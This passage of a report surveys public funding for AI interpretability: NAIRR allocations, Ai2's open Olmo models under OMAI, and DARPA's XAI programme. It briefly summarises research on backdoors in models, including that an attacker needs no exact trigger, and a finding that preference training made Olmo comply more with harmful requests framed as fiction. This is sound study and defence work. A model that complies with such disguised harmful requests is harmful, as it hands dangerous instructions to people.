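The awards that followed in May 2024 covered a wider range of subjects than the call. FedScoop's *NSF, Energy announce first 35 projects to access National AI Research Resource* describes projects on subjects from language model safety to aquatic science and agricultural pests. Of the 35 projects, 27 got time on NSF-funded machines and eight on Energy Department machines, including the Summit supercomputer. Reviewers had judged about 50 proposals favourably, but there was not enough computing time for all of them.

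The same month, the pilot opened a broader call. The Argonne Leadership Computing Facility's *NAIRR Program* page lists the call's 13 focus areas. One covers AI safety, reliability, security and privacy, but none mentions interpretability.

The word "interpretability" returned in 2025. In April, *Overview of NSF's Office of Advanced Cyberinfrastructure* (Antypas, 2025) listed NAIRR's fourth goal as advancing "public trust in AI". By September, after the White House had published its AI Action Plan, NSF's *Foundations for Operating the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource* (2025) had changed the goal to advancing "AI interpretability, security, and trust". The same three words appear in the first of the pilot's six updated focus areas. That area also covers AI methods that enable scientific discovery, so a team using AI to find new materials fits it as well as a team studying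 how a model works.

### How an allocation works

Applicants must work at an organisation physically in the United States, but they need US citizenship only to use a few restricted machines. Universities, non-profits and government bodies are eligible, and so are start-ups and small businesses with federal grants. The project must involve AI, and its results must be open.

*Getting Access to NAIRR Pilot Resources* (Dahan, Michael and colleagues, 2026) describes four routes to access: ordinary research projects, teaching, small start-up projects, and "deep partnerships" in which a team works closely with one company. Most research goes through the first, which *Requesting Resources via the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) Pilot* (Michael and Middelkoop, 2025) explains step by step.

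To apply, a team writes up to three pages on its scientific goal, the computing and storage it needs, the support it wants and its own experience. At least two reviewers read each proposal in a monthly cycle. They consider whether the project fits the focus areas, the team is ready to start, the method is feasible and the team needs NAIRR. A matching committee, with a representative from every provider, then assigns the project to a machine and can change the amount of computing it receives. The team hears within three months, gets its accounts one to three weeks later and has 12 months to use the time.

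Companies sit on the matching committee, but teams that want only government-funded machines can ask to be hidden from them. This may matter to researchers studying flaws in those companies' models.

Michael and Middelkoop warn that many proposals fail because of their arithmetic. In one of their examples, a team asks for 18,000 node-hours on a machine with four GPUs per node, or 72,000 GPU-hours. The team's only justification is that similar experiments took between 500 and 2,000 GPU-hours, and it doesn't explain how it got from those figures to the total. Another team, whose proposal they rate as excellent, plans 200 training runs and cites its earlier finding that one run takes about 500 GPU-hours on an A100. It would do 100 of the runs on GPUs, for a total of 50,000 GPU-hours, and the rest on a different kind of chip.

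A group training sparse autoencoders can easily write this kind of proposal, because it can estimate the computing time by multiplying the hours per run by the number of layers and settings it wants to try. Training cross-layer transcoders for a nine-billion-parameter model takes thousands of GPU-hours, which would be a modest request.

Exploratory work is much harder to justify. A team that kept Llama 3.1 405B loaded on one eight-GPU node for a year would use 70,080 GPU-hours, more than the excellent proposal asked for, and the GPUs would sit idle most of the time. NSF seems aware of the problem, since Antypas noted among the lessons of the pilot's first year that access to computing "may need to be faster and more interactive". For now, NDIF suits exploratory work better than an allocation does.

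The start-up route is faster. A team fills in a form, hears back within two weeks and gets up to three months on one machine. This is mainly for measuring how much computing time a full project would need, but it can also produce research. In its two-year review, NSF describes a start-up allocation to Cornell University for KnotGym, a test of whether AI systems can tie and untie virtual knots. The team presented the work at NeurIPS, one of the main AI conferences.

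An allocation doesn't usually come with an engineer. In June 2025, however, NSF gave the Pittsburgh Supercomputing Center (PSC) extra money to assign a staff collaborator to each of the 30 NAIRR projects on its Bridges-2 machine. This help could be as useful as the GPU-hours to interpretability groups, because their experiments on large models need a lot of engineering.

### Demand and supply

Researchers had requested nearly 100 million GPU-hours by early 2025, according to *One Year In*, a post by OpenMined, one of the pilot's non-profit partners. The machines on Michael and Middelkoop's list of federally supported resources have 3,464 NVIDIA GPUs in total, including 1,360 H100s or closely related Grace Hopper chips. If all 3,464 ran around the clock, they would provide about 30 million GPU-hours a year. In about a year, researchers had therefore requested more than three times what these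 machines could provide in that time, and the machines also have other users.

This comparison is rough. Some requests were for company clouds or Energy Department machines, which the total excludes, and an hour on an H100 equals several on the oldest chips. Requests also overstate need. Antypas counted just over 600 requests by April 2025, averaging around 170,000 GPU-hours, over three times the size of the excellent proposal. A few enormous requests probably account for much of the total.

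NSF had approved 350 projects by then, somewhat under 60% of requests, though some of the rest may still have been under review. An approved project doesn't always get what it asked for. The NAIRR Pilot's *Frequently Asked Questions* says that when a good proposal needs more than its chosen machine has available, staff move it to one that can meet the need "to the extent possible".

By NSF's count, the pilot has grown from 35 projects in May 2024 to more than 800 by September 2026. *Strengthening America's AI Ecosystem* (Bruch, 2026) reports about 900, including educators as well as research teams, across all 50 states. These are counts of awards, so they show demand for the resource but not what recipients achieved with it.

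It is also uncertain how much computing time researchers would have got without NAIRR. They can apply for several of the same machines without a grant through ACCESS, NSF's older allocation programme, and some NAIRR projects would probably have got time that way. NAIRR's clearest additions are the donated resources, the start-up route and a focus on AI.

### What companies donate

Of the projects under way in March 2025, 266 had resources from federal agencies and 172 had resources from industry, and some had both. Antypas called the public-private model "VERY advantageous" because it offers a richer mix of resources than the government could alone.

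Donors can also stop giving. Michael and Middelkoop listed cloud computing from NVIDIA, Amazon and Google as "on pause" in September 2025, and Dahan and colleagues still listed it that way in January 2026. Google was one of 26 partners in April 2025 but is not among the 25 on the NAIRR Pilot's *Current Opportunities* page from spring 2026. Microsoft, IBM and a smaller company, Voltage Park, were still offering cloud computing in January 2026.

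Some donations are of little use for interpretability. OpenAI and Anthropic are listed as providers of model services, which give no access to activations. The number of partners is therefore a poor measure of how much NAIRR can offer a team that wants to run interventions.

### What the $35 million buys

NSF awarded the operations centre to the San Diego Supercomputer Center, which is working with the Texas Advanced Computing Center. The award is a cooperative agreement worth $35 million over five years.

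NSF's solicitation does not allow the centre to use its funding to acquire or operate the hardware that researchers use, to do research itself, or to run competitions for choosing and funding new resources. The centre may operate only supporting equipment.

The money pays for people and software. The centre has to help users, connect datasets and models to NAIRR, and build a website where researchers can find and request resources. It also has to work with the agencies and companies that provide resources, and set up a forum with an elected board through which users can complain or make suggestions. It has 12 months to replace the pilot's website and to submit a plan for taking over allocations and user support. NSF will review the centre after 24 months and may renew the award for another five years.

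The task force expected this kind of organisation to cost eight or nine times as much as the centre does. The comparison is a little unfair, because NSF still pays separate teams to handle the pilot's allocations and support, but the centre is clearly small. Its annual budget is less than 3% of the $249 million that the office responsible for research computing spent in 2025 (NSF, 2026).

The centre's most useful product for interpretability might be data. NSF requires it to develop measures of success tied to NAIRR's four goals, one of which includes interpretability, and to submit within six months an updated plan for collecting them. The solicitation's examples are general: numbers of users, patents and start-ups, and the share of papers at top AI conferences that acknowledge NAIRR. The centre could add the number of interpretability proposals, how many succeeded and how many GPU-hours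 they got.

### Where the money for computers is

The money for hardware comes from other budgets. The Texas centre is building NSF's Leadership-Class Computing Facility, which Antypas said would cost about $457 million and expected to begin operating in the 2027 fiscal year. The centre's director, Dan Stanzione, told Bruch that the facility will provide the computing NAIRR users need "for discovery at scale". But AI researchers will have to share it with researchers from all other sciences, including those who model storms and galaxies.

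In August 2026, NSF also announced a $100 million programme of state and regional AI infrastructure hubs. Universities, state and local governments, companies and philanthropists are to work together to expand access to computing and train people to use it, in coordination with the NAIRR centre. NSF presents the hubs as a way to do science with AI. An interpretability group may benefit if its region gets one.

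The Energy Department's plans are far larger. *PRESIDENT RELEASES FY 27 BUDGET REQUEST*, a summary of the president's 2027 request, lists $1.2 billion for seven AI supercomputers at the Argonne and Oak Ridge national laboratories. Argonne also wants a centre with 100,000 GPUs. The centre's first phase would need at least $6 billion of private investment over 18 months, with NVIDIA supplying the GPUs (Smith, 2026, *Argonne Seeks Industry Input on National AI Supercomputing Center*). In July 2026, the laboratory was still asking companies and universities how they might help.

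| Plan or award | Amount | Status | Research computers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task force's plan for NAIRR | $2.6 billion over six years | Congress never funded it | Yes |
| NAIRR operations centre | $35 million over five years | Began in 2026 | No |
| State and regional hubs | $100 million | Open programme | Access to them |
| Leadership-Class Computing Facility | About $457 million | Due in fiscal 2027 | Yes, for all sciences |
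| Seven Energy Department supercomputers | $1.2 billion | Budget request for 2027 | Yes |
| Argonne's 100,000-GPU centre | At least $6 billion, private | Early planning | Yes |

If Argonne builds its centre, 4% of the centre's GPUs would outnumber the 3,464 on the NAIRR list. But Argonne intends the centre for science, engineering and medicine. The Energy Department has lent machines to NAIRR since the pilot's first round. In *National AI Research Resource Pilot Awards First Round Access to 35 Projects*, the department also invited researchers to compete for time on its fastest machines through a separate programme, INCITE. Interpretability groups could ask for time on Argonne's new machines, but they would be competing with the scientists the machines are intended for.

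The same budget request would instead cut NSF to $3.96 billion, nearly 55% below 2026, according to Harvard University's *President Trump Releases FY27 Budget Request* (2026). It would also direct NSF to prioritise AI and a few other fields. Congress decides the budget and may reject the cut. A cut that deep could hurt NAIRR even if NSF protected funding for its computers, because an allocation of computing time doesn't pay researchers' salaries. The pilot's researchers bring their own funding from foundations and 11 agencies, including NSF.

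### The CREATE AI Act

No law establishes NAIRR, so NSF could close it in a bad budget year. The CREATE AI Act would establish it permanently. Committees in both chambers approved an earlier version in 2024, and Axios (2024) reported that it was ready for votes in the full House and Senate, but it did not become law before that Congress ended.

The House Science Committee approved the current version, H.R. 2385, by 29 votes to none in June 2026, with technical changes and a new requirement that NAIRR's resources work with one another. Supporters include an industry group, the engineers' association IEEE-USA and the advocacy organisation ARI. In *CREATE AI Act Passes House Committee*, ARI spokesman MacKenzie says the bill would expand access for researchers, students and small businesses. After the committee vote, the bill still had to pass the full House and the Senate. If it does not become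 law before this Congress ends in early January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

The unanimous committee vote suggests that NAIRR is held up by competition for floor time rather than by opposition. Most bills like this never reach the floor. Passing the act would not guarantee any computing, because Congress sets spending separately each year. Its main benefit would be stability, which could make it easier for companies to commit resources and for researchers to plan projects longer than a year.

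### How many projects study interpretability

NAIRR publishes the title, abstract and allocated resources of each project, so its interpretability projects could be counted in full. Three shorter lists give a rough idea of the number: eight projects that IBM and the AI Alliance, an industry coalition, selected for a deep partnership; 13 that NAIRR's website featured in spring 2026; and four highlights from Antypas's 2025 talk. Of these 25 projects, one (4%) has a title or description showing that it studies how a model computes its outputs. At that rate, 800 projects would include 32 such projects.

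This estimate is weak because the sample is small and isn't random. Even with a random sample of 25, the true share could be anywhere from almost zero to about 20%. A website is more likely to feature projects on farm robots and cancer treatment than on attention heads, so interpretability's real share may be higher, but it would have to be several times higher to reach a fifth of the projects.

The one clear interpretability project is CLEARBOX, led by Deepti Ghadiyaram at Boston University. It focuses on "interpreting and improving" models that handle both images and text. The AI Alliance's *NAIRR Deep Partnership Program* page lists the project but no publications from it.

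Two related projects have published results. One is Hubble, a set of fully open language models that a team from the University of Southern California and the Max Planck Institute created to study why such models memorise their training data. NAIRR staff credit the pilot with making it possible. The team inserted extra passages into the training data for some of the models. Researchers therefore know exactly which text each model was trained on and how often, which makes Hubble valuable for interpretability even though its own subject is memorisation. Few university groups could pay to train such a set of models, so Hubble is one of the better examples of NAIRR supporting research that would not otherwise have happened.

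Jeff Bilmes's group at the University of Washington worked on backdoors, hidden behaviours that a particular trigger sets off in a model. The group found that whether a method removes them depends on the model's original training objective. This is safety research about what training does to a model, but the main result is about behaviour. If both projects counted as interpretability, the share would rise to 12%.

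### Whether to reserve a share

NSF could set aside part of NAIRR's computing for interpretability so that it doesn't have to compete with all other research. Supporters can point out that interpretability is among NAIRR's goals but no GPUs are reserved for it. Reviewers have to judge "potential for near-term progress", which is easier to show for a cancer project than for a study of how a model represents truth. Researchers in physics or medicine can also turn to Energy Department machines and other agencies, while few public programmes exist for studying AI models.

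A reserve needn't be large. Five per cent of the GPUs on the NAIRR list would be about 173, which could provide 1.5 million GPU-hours a year. If a set of cross-layer transcoders took 5,000 GPU-hours to train, that would be enough to train 300 sets a year.

There may not be 300 teams ready to use a 5% reserve. If only about 32 of NAIRR's projects since 2024 have studied interpretability, the reserved time could sit idle or go to weak proposals while good ones in other fields wait. The reserve would also encourage researchers to relabel their work as interpretability. Many applied projects include a chart of which inputs influenced a prediction, and NSF would have to decide whether that qualifies.

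The first call gave priority to interpretability and safety research, which is a weaker measure than reserving computing time for it. Some of the time still went to projects on pests and aquatic science, while about 15 well-reviewed proposals got none. There may have been too few good safety proposals, or reviewers may not have applied the priority strictly. The pilot could settle this by publishing how many proposals came from each field and how many of those succeeded.

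Until it does, open competition is the better default for allocating GPU-hours, because there is no evidence that good interpretability proposals are losing. If the figures showed that they were, a reserve for interpretability would limit waste by returning unused hours to other fields every few months.

The case for setting aside hardware for a shared model service is stronger, because the application process would be a barrier to exploratory work even if more applications succeeded. NCSA, which hosts NDIF's GPUs, already offers time on its Delta and DeltaAI systems through NAIRR, according to NCSA's *Partnerships* page. Ten more eight-GPU nodes for NDIF would use about 2% of the GPU-hours on the NAIRR list, and researchers could use them without writing a proposal. NSF should first ask NDIF how busy its existing nodes are.

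## OMAI: public money for fully open models

NDIF hosts models that companies have already trained and published. NSF is also paying for new models through a project called Open Multimodal AI Infrastructure to Accelerate Science (OMAI). Some of these models handle images and video as well as text. The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a non-profit in Seattle, leads the project. Ai2 publishes its main language models with their training data, code and intermediate checkpoints, so researchers can study how a model came to behave as it does.

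### The award

NSF announced OMAI in August 2025, with $75 million of its own money and $77 million from NVIDIA. NSF's award record, *Open Multimodal AI Infrastructure to Accelerate Science*, lists a cooperative agreement from 15 August 2025 to 31 July 2030, with $18.1 million obligated so far. CPS-VO's *NSF & NVIDIA Partner to Develop Fully Open AI Models* describes NVIDIA's share as "technology, resources, and expertise", so it is not all cash.

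In return, Ai2 must produce a suite of up-to-date open models, open-source interfaces for scientific work, documentation, and training for early-career researchers. The long-term plan is to offer all this as a service at little or no cost. None of it is specific to interpretability. Teams at four universities also receive support, including one at the University of Hawaiʻi at Hilo, which gets over $1.4 million (UH Hilo, 2025).

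NSF's share is more than eight times the size of its NDIF award, mainly because training models is expensive. *Olmo 3* (2025), Ai2's technical report on its main language models, gives a training speed of 1,960 tokens (pieces of words) per second per GPU for the 32-billion-parameter version. At that speed, a trillion tokens takes about 142,000 GPU-hours. Six trillion, the most that Ai2 used for the previous generation, would take about 850,000 GPU-hours, or 17 times as many as the NAIRR proposal that Michael and Middelkoop rated as excellent. These figures cover only the final run, and Ai2's *Open by design* (2026) estimates that exploratory work can make up 82% of a training effort.

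### What Ai2 has released

On its project page, Ai2's *NSF OMAI*, the institute lists these releases after the award:

| Date | Release | What it is |
|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | Olmo 3 | Language models with 7 and 32 billion parameters |
| November 2025 | DR Tulu | Training recipe for agents that research long answers |
| December 2025 | Bolmo | Versions of Olmo 3 that read text byte by byte |
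| December 2025 | Molmo 2 | Models for images and video |
| January 2026 | SERA | Coding agents |
| March 2026 | Olmo Hybrid | 7-billion-parameter language model with a more efficient design |
| March 2026 | MolmoPoint | Model that points to things in images |

In May 2026, Ai2 started using the project's own cluster of NVIDIA B300 systems, which is outside Austin, Texas, according to GeekWire. On 30 November, Ai2 released Olmicro, a suite of five small language models. A day later it released a four-billion-parameter research agent, described in its *Introducing DR Tulu 2*.

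Ai2 would probably have released some of this without NSF. It published its first fully open language model, OLMo, in February 2024. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) describes a second generation of up to 32 billion parameters, again with data, code and checkpoints. Olmo 3 came out three months after the award and six months before the cluster started running. Ai2's project page also includes a training recipe dated July 2025, the month before the award. The evidence that public money made a difference is stronger for Olmicro, because Ai2 gives its training times on B300 nodes, which the OMAI cluster also uses.

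### What training data and checkpoints add

A researcher who has only a model's parameters can find which components produce an answer, but not what in the training data caused those components to form.

The simplest way to trace an output to training text is to search the data for the same words. Ai2 has a tool that links generated text to training data, according to GeekWire's *Allen Institute for AI*. An exact match is good evidence that the model was trained on a passage, but only weak evidence that the passage caused the output, because the model may have learned the same fact from many paraphrases.

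Checkpoints let researchers study how a mechanism forms during training. To find out when an induction head appears, for example, a researcher can give every checkpoint the same repeated sequences and measure how strongly each attention head copies what followed the same token earlier in the sequence. If one head starts copying at the checkpoint where the model gets better at predicting repeated text, the researcher can switch that head off to see whether the improvement disappears. A researcher can also resume training from an early checkpoint with one kind of text left out to see whether the head still forms.

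Ai2 built Olmicro for this kind of work. *Introducing Olmicro* describes five models, with 275 million to 2.7 billion parameters, and a total of 1,707 checkpoints, most of them 1,000 training steps apart. A mechanism that forms within 1,000 steps would seem to appear suddenly. The smallest model takes about a day to pretrain on eight B300 GPUs, or roughly 200 GPU-hours, so a university group could afford to train it several times with different data. The largest takes about 21,500 GPU-hours.

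Olmicro's design limits what researchers can learn from it about other models. Only 20% of its layers use full attention. The rest are recurrent and keep a running summary of the text instead of looking back at each earlier word. Induction heads are attention heads, so they may form at a different time, or work differently, with so few attention layers. Olmicro is also too new for outsiders to have published much on it. When Olmicro came out, Ai2 highlighted four outside studies of Ai2's earlier releases, on unintended behaviours, gaps in medical knowledge, the origins of reasoning and the reuse of human-written text. As Ai2 describes them, none tracks an internal mechanism through training.

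Training data also helps researchers check what a feature means. Suppose a sparse autoencoder finds a feature that responds to legal disclaimers. A researcher who has only the parameters must choose text to test it on, and may never try the other things it responds to. Access to the training data lets the researcher run a random sample through the model, see which passages activate the feature, and check whether it responds to disclaimers in general or to one sentence that appeared on a million websites. Retraining a small model without disclaimers would show whether the feature depends on them.

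### A study of where social reasoning comes from

Glenn Matlin and Chandreyi Chakraborty of Georgia Tech used Olmo 3 to find out which kinds of training text taught it to interpret people's beliefs, emotions and intentions. Ai2's *How a Georgia Tech team used the open Olmo stack* gives an account of their method, which relies on influence functions. These estimate how much a single training document affected the model's answer to a particular question. In the standard version, the score for document *d* and question *q* is

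g(q)ᵀ H⁻¹ g(d)

Here g(d) and g(q) are gradients. They list how much the model's error on the document and on the question, respectively, would change if each parameter increased slightly. H describes how the gradient of the training error changes as the parameters change. The score is positive if more training on the document would reduce the error on the question. For a model with 7 billion parameters, H would have 49 billion billion entries, so researchers have to approximate it.

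Olmo 3's training data, Dolma 3, contains about 1.26 billion documents in 576 categories of topic and format. Matlin and Chakraborty sampled about 5.68 million of them, or 0.45%, with documents from every category. They scored the sample against four sets of questions and combined the results into one score per category. SocialIQA, about everyday social situations, and ARC-Challenge, about school science, test reasoning. The other two sets test factual knowledge and come from the social science and the science and technology parts of the MMLU exam.

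The profile for social science knowledge looked much more like those for the science questions than like the one for SocialIQA, the other social subject. On SocialIQA, the model's answers depended unusually heavily on literature, writing about social life, customer support and question-and-answer threads. Text with a lot of dialogue also mattered more for both reasoning tests than for either knowledge test.

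These scores are estimates, so the researchers checked them by making Olmo 3 "unlearn" the most influential documents in literature, the category most closely connected to social reasoning. The model's SocialIQA score fell further than when it unlearned random documents from the same category.

The comparison is well chosen because it accounts for the general damage that unlearning can cause. Since both sets of documents were literature, the extra damage suggests that the scores had identified documents that mattered. The comparison doesn't test whether literature matters more than other categories. Unlearning a document may also leave the model in a different state from never having seen it, so training a model from scratch without the documents would be a cleaner test. Olmicro makes this practical, at least for small models.

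The study is borderline interpretability research. It uses the model's gradients and changes its parameters, but it connects behaviour to data and doesn't identify the components that do the reasoning. It still clearly needed a fully open model, because nobody outside Meta could sample Llama's training data in this way.

### A use in safety research

Goodfire, the interpretability company that sponsored the workshop at Northeastern, also used Olmo's openness to study preference training. In this late stage of training, developers show the model pairs of responses and train it to favour the kind marked as better. Ai2 reports that preference training improved Olmo's general abilities but also made it more likely to comply with harmful requests, such as those for dangerous instructions presented as fiction.

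Goodfire traced part of the problem to individual pairs in which the preferred response encouraged compliance and the rejected one discouraged it. The company then tested changes to the data meant to reduce the problem without losing the other improvements. Goodfire also used its method to find changes in Olmo's behavior that nobody had thought to look for, such as a greater willingness after preference training to write fan fiction in which characters relaxing in a pond pass gas and kill the fish.

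The fish are harmless, but a developer who tests only for known problems would miss a dangerous change of the same kind. Goodfire could have measured the harmful compliance with the parameters alone, but it could not have found the training examples that caused it. Ai2 wrote the accounts of both this study and the Georgia Tech one, and has an interest in showing that its models are useful. Still, what the teams did clearly shows that they needed the training data.

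### Whether the models are too weak

Olmo models are competitive for their size. On Ai2's own set of tests, the largest Olmicro model scored 56.5. SmolLM3, a slightly larger open model trained on more than twice as much text, scored 56.7. But the largest Olmo 3 model is less than a tenth the size of the biggest models on NDIF.

OMAI is unlikely to close this gap. Its two funders contribute an average of about $30 million a year, while frontier companies spend billions on computing. Ai2's chief executive, Ali Farhadi, left in March 2026 to pursue large-scale research. Board chair Bill Hilf told GeekWire that it is "really hard to do extreme-scale model work inside of a nonprofit". Microsoft also hired some of Ai2's top researchers that month. Hilf said OMAI would not be affected, and Iz Beltagy, a member of the original OLMo team, has since returned to lead research on the models.

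A weaker model is good enough for many questions about training. Olmo 3 reasons about social situations and sometimes complies with harmful requests, so researchers can study how it came to do both, but they can't use it to study abilities it lacks. Results about its data may not apply to other models, because Llama and DeepSeek learned from different text. A company can still use the same research method on its own data.

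### Whether this is interpretability funding

NSF has mostly presented OMAI as a way to speed up other sciences. A month before the award, *Statement from NSF Chief of Staff Brian Stone* described the coming project as infrastructure "to drive AI for science", and NSF's first planned applications include new materials and protein function. An interpretability researcher could reasonably worry that Ai2 will focus on tools for these applications.

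However, the award record gives a second purpose. According to the record, most AI scientists "cannot study, experiment directly with, or improve" the best models because these are proprietary. Ai2 (2025) also lists "advancing the science of AI itself" among the project's aims. Ai2 built the Olmicro suite after researchers asked for small models they could study on modest hardware, which is evidence that it takes this aim seriously.

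Most of the $75 million would be needed to build models for scientists anyway, so it shouldn't all be counted as spending on interpretability. Publishing the data and checkpoints costs little by comparison. This makes openness good value for interpretability, but it also means the field depends on choices that Ai2 makes for other reasons. For example, Olmicro's recurrent layers save memory on long texts, which is useful to many people but awkward for researchers who study attention.

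### Whether companies already do this

Companies publish the parameters of much stronger models for free. Public money spent on weaker, fully open models is not wasted, because researchers also get information about the training data. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined 16 notable open releases and found that none included the information about training data that the Open Source Initiative's definition requires. Companies have good reasons to withhold it, since the data could help competitors and lead to copyright claims.

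Other groups besides Ai2 release fully open models. Mozilla describes a Swiss public consortium that trained a model on public supercomputers and released its parameters, data and code. Researchers have relied on Pythia's checkpoints since 2023, though its largest model scores around chance on MMLU. A few more such projects would weaken the case for OMAI, but there are few now, and they are useful for different things.

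Company support can also disappear, and OMAI depends on a company for half its budget. Lambert (2026) argues in *Open-source AI without Jensen* that NVIDIA's generous funding of open models will very likely end after the resignation of its chief executive, Jensen Huang. Lambert knows the field well but is not neutral, since he worked on OLMo 2 and wants more support for open models. He also notes that NVIDIA still has a financial reason to support them, to keep power from concentrating in a few large customers that would develop their own chips. The OMAI cluster is already running, which limits the immediate damage if NVIDIA withdraws. NSF's agreement lasts until July 2030, but its $75 million would not cover NVIDIA's share as well as its own.

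## DARPA's Explainable AI programme, 2017 to 2021

DARPA set the goal for its Explainable AI programme (XAI), whereas NDIF, NAIRR and OMAI give researchers tools and mostly let them choose their own questions. DARPA hired 12 teams to pursue that goal for four years, and the teams tested their systems on thousands of people. XAI ended in 2021, so it has a full record to judge, which the newer NSF projects don't have yet.

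DARPA wanted people who rely on an AI system to understand why it made a decision, where it is strong or weak, and how it will behave in future. The intended users were not AI researchers. Gunning and Aha, in *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program* (2019), describe an intelligence analyst who must decide whether to follow up a system's recommendation, and an operator who sends an autonomous vehicle on a mission.

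### How a DARPA programme works

A DARPA programme depends heavily on its manager, who shapes the call for proposals and oversees the teams. DARPA hires managers for a few years at a time, often on loan from other organisations. David Gunning, XAI's first manager, was on loan from Pacific Northwest National Laboratory and had already run the DARPA project that produced Apple's voice assistant Siri. Matt Turek managed the programme by its end.

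DARPA published its call for proposals, *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, in August 2016, and the teams started work nine months later. DARPA offered contracts, cooperative agreements and a more flexible arrangement called an "other transaction", but no grants. It also excluded research that would mainly make small improvements to existing methods.

The teams had to submit monthly reports on their progress and spending, host a site visit at least once a year, attend six review meetings and deliver their source code. They had to demonstrate working systems after six and 12 months and then go through three evaluations, the first soon after the second demonstration.

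DARPA planned to make these tests more comparable over time. In Phase 1, which ran for 18 months, each team worked on a problem it had chosen. In the 30 months of Phase 2, the teams were to work on shared problems set by a government evaluator, the Naval Research Laboratory. That plan seems to have loosened, because by 2019 Gunning and Aha described the Phase 2 problems as chosen by the developers and the evaluator together, and at least one team ran its final study on a game of its own design. Turek's July 2021 presentation of the programme's results listed general lessons and individual successes but no ranking of methods on a common test.

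### Teams and budget

Eleven teams built explainable systems. Five worked on data analysis (such as recognising activities in video), three on autonomous systems, and three on both. A twelfth team, led by the Florida Institute for Human and Machine Cognition, studied the psychology of explanation and advised the others on how to measure success.

XAI received $11.1 million in the 2017 fiscal year, according to DARPA's *RDT&E Project Justification* (2018). DARPA's *RDT&E Project Justification* (2019) lists $17.4 million for 2018, $18.8 million for 2019 and a request of $26.1 million for 2020. These figures add up to about $73 million, close to NSF's share of OMAI. The true total could be higher, because the programme ran into the 2021 fiscal year, or lower, because DARPA doesn't always get what it requests (it had asked for $22 million for 2019).

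An equal split of the $73 million would give each team about $6 million. Charles River Analytics, a company that led one team, valued its four-year contract at close to $8 million, which it shared with Brown University, the University of Massachusetts and another company.

### Three technical routes

DARPA expected a trade-off between accuracy and explainability. Deep networks were usually the most accurate models and the hardest to explain, while decision trees were easy to explain but less accurate. The agency funded three ways of improving the trade-off.

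Some teams modified deep networks to also produce explanations, an approach DARPA called "deep explanation". Raytheon BBN, a defence contractor, matched individual neurons to familiar concepts, such as wheels and handlebars. When the network recognised a bicycle, the system could use the active neurons to explain in a sentence that the object was a bicycle because it had two wheels and handlebars. The team led by the University of California, Berkeley, trained additional networks to explain a model's decisions.

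Other teams built models that people could interpret from the start. The University of Texas at Dallas worked on a family of models that includes decision trees, which reach an answer through a series of simple tests. Those tests explain the answer completely, although a very large tree can still be hard to follow.

The third route, "model induction", treats a finished model as a black box. DARPA cited a 2016 method by Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, which changes parts of an input, records how the output changes and fits a simple model to the results. For a spam filter, the simple model might show that the word "free" influenced the output most. Texas A&M University used a related approach, in which a simpler model learns to mimic a deep one.

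Most of this work differs from current research on language models. The teams studied image classifiers, video systems, game-playing agents and simulated drones. Google researchers published the transformer, the design behind today's language models, in June 2017, a month after XAI started. DARPA also wanted to help people use a system, whereas a researcher who overwrites activations wants to know what a component does. Model induction does not examine the model's internals, so it has the same limits as any study of outputs alone.

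A few projects came closer to today's interpretability research. Raytheon BBN's labelled neurons are an early version of the search for meaningful features. Carnegie Mellon University improved influence functions, the method used in the Georgia Tech study of Olmo 3. Charles River Analytics trained autoencoders on the activations of a network that detects pedestrians, then added and removed concepts to see how the network's output changed. But in its later work on games, the company modelled only how an agent's surroundings affected its actions. *Brittle AI, Causal Confusion, and Bad Mental Models* (Druce, Niehaus and colleagues, 2021), the team's own account, suggests adding activations as future work.

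### Tests with people

The Naval Research Laboratory gave the teams a template for their experiments. Participants did a task with an AI system that explained every decision, explained only some things or explained nothing. For comparison, they also used a standard system without explanations. The template had five measures:

- **Goodness:** how well the explanation meets criteria set in advance
- **Satisfaction:** how complete, useful and accurate the user thinks it is
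- **Mental model:** whether the user understands the system well enough to predict what it will do in new situations
- **Task performance:** how well the user does the job with the system's help
- **Appropriate trust:** whether the user knows when to rely on the system and when not to

Turek reports 12,700 participants in total. About 10,800 worked through a study on their own, often on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks. Researchers guided the other 1,900 in person or by video.

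People preferred systems that explained their decisions, but the explanations improved people's performance only when the task was hard enough that they needed help. Explanations helped more when the AI was wrong, and were especially valuable in unusual cases. Explanations that took a lot of effort to interpret could make performance worse. These lessons are plausible and useful to designers, but Turek gives no effect sizes, and the only source he lists for them is a 2019 report on Phase 1, when each team was still using its own test problem.

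He also reports that people trusted a self-driving system much more when they could give it advice than when it only gave them explanations. The Berkeley team found that advice also made the car safer, which is better evidence that advice helps, because greater trust is an improvement only if the system deserves it.

Some individual projects had clearer results. Rutgers University and GE Healthcare built a system that explained its diagnoses of collapsed lungs by showing radiologists similar scans from its training data. Radiologists could then predict the algorithm's answer better than they could diagnose the condition. This suggests that they had learned something about the algorithm and weren't just assuming it would agree with them.

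The Berkeley team's Guided Zoom uses explanations to correct a classifier without human help. It checks whether the parts of an image that led to a decision resemble the evidence for the predicted class in the training data. Accuracy rose from 82.3% to 85.0% on birds, from 86.9% to 88.3% on dogs and from 87.5% to 88.9% on aircraft. These modest gains removed between 11% and 15% of the errors.

Carnegie Mellon's work is the most relevant to AI safety. The team built a tool for finding backdoors, the hidden behaviours that Bilmes's group later studied with NAIRR computing. The tool generates altered images that fool a suspect classifier. The user looks for a pattern in them that might be the trigger, such as a patch of colour, and tests it on other images. As of September 2020, a person using the tool did better than the best automated systems alone. The team also found that an attacker doesn't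 need the exact trigger to exploit a backdoor, so people other than the original attacker could do it.

### A game with planted faults

Druce and colleagues describe one user study in which participants played a small custom game in StarCraft II, a strategy game. Participants defended a base with two groups of five marines against waves of three enemies. They could control both groups or hand one over to an AI. They scored up to 300 points per wave for keeping the marines alive and the base intact.

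The researchers had deliberately made the AI fail in about a third of the waves. One version stopped shooting and walked towards the enemy whenever an enemy was in the bottom left of the map and the player had an odd number of marines. Participants therefore had good reason to learn when to use the AI.

Participants played first without the AI, then with it, and again after studying explanations of its past actions. A typical explanation listed the factors behind a choice, such as the number of enemies in the top half of the map and the health of the marines. After the explanations, participants understood the AI better and scored higher. Some worked around the AI's faults by luring enemies out of the bottom left corner. The team found no evidence of significant improvement without explanations.

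Researchers also taught participants to use the interface and had them read explanations aloud and reflect on them. The study therefore shows that explanations worked when combined with coaching, and a soldier in the field might get much less coaching.

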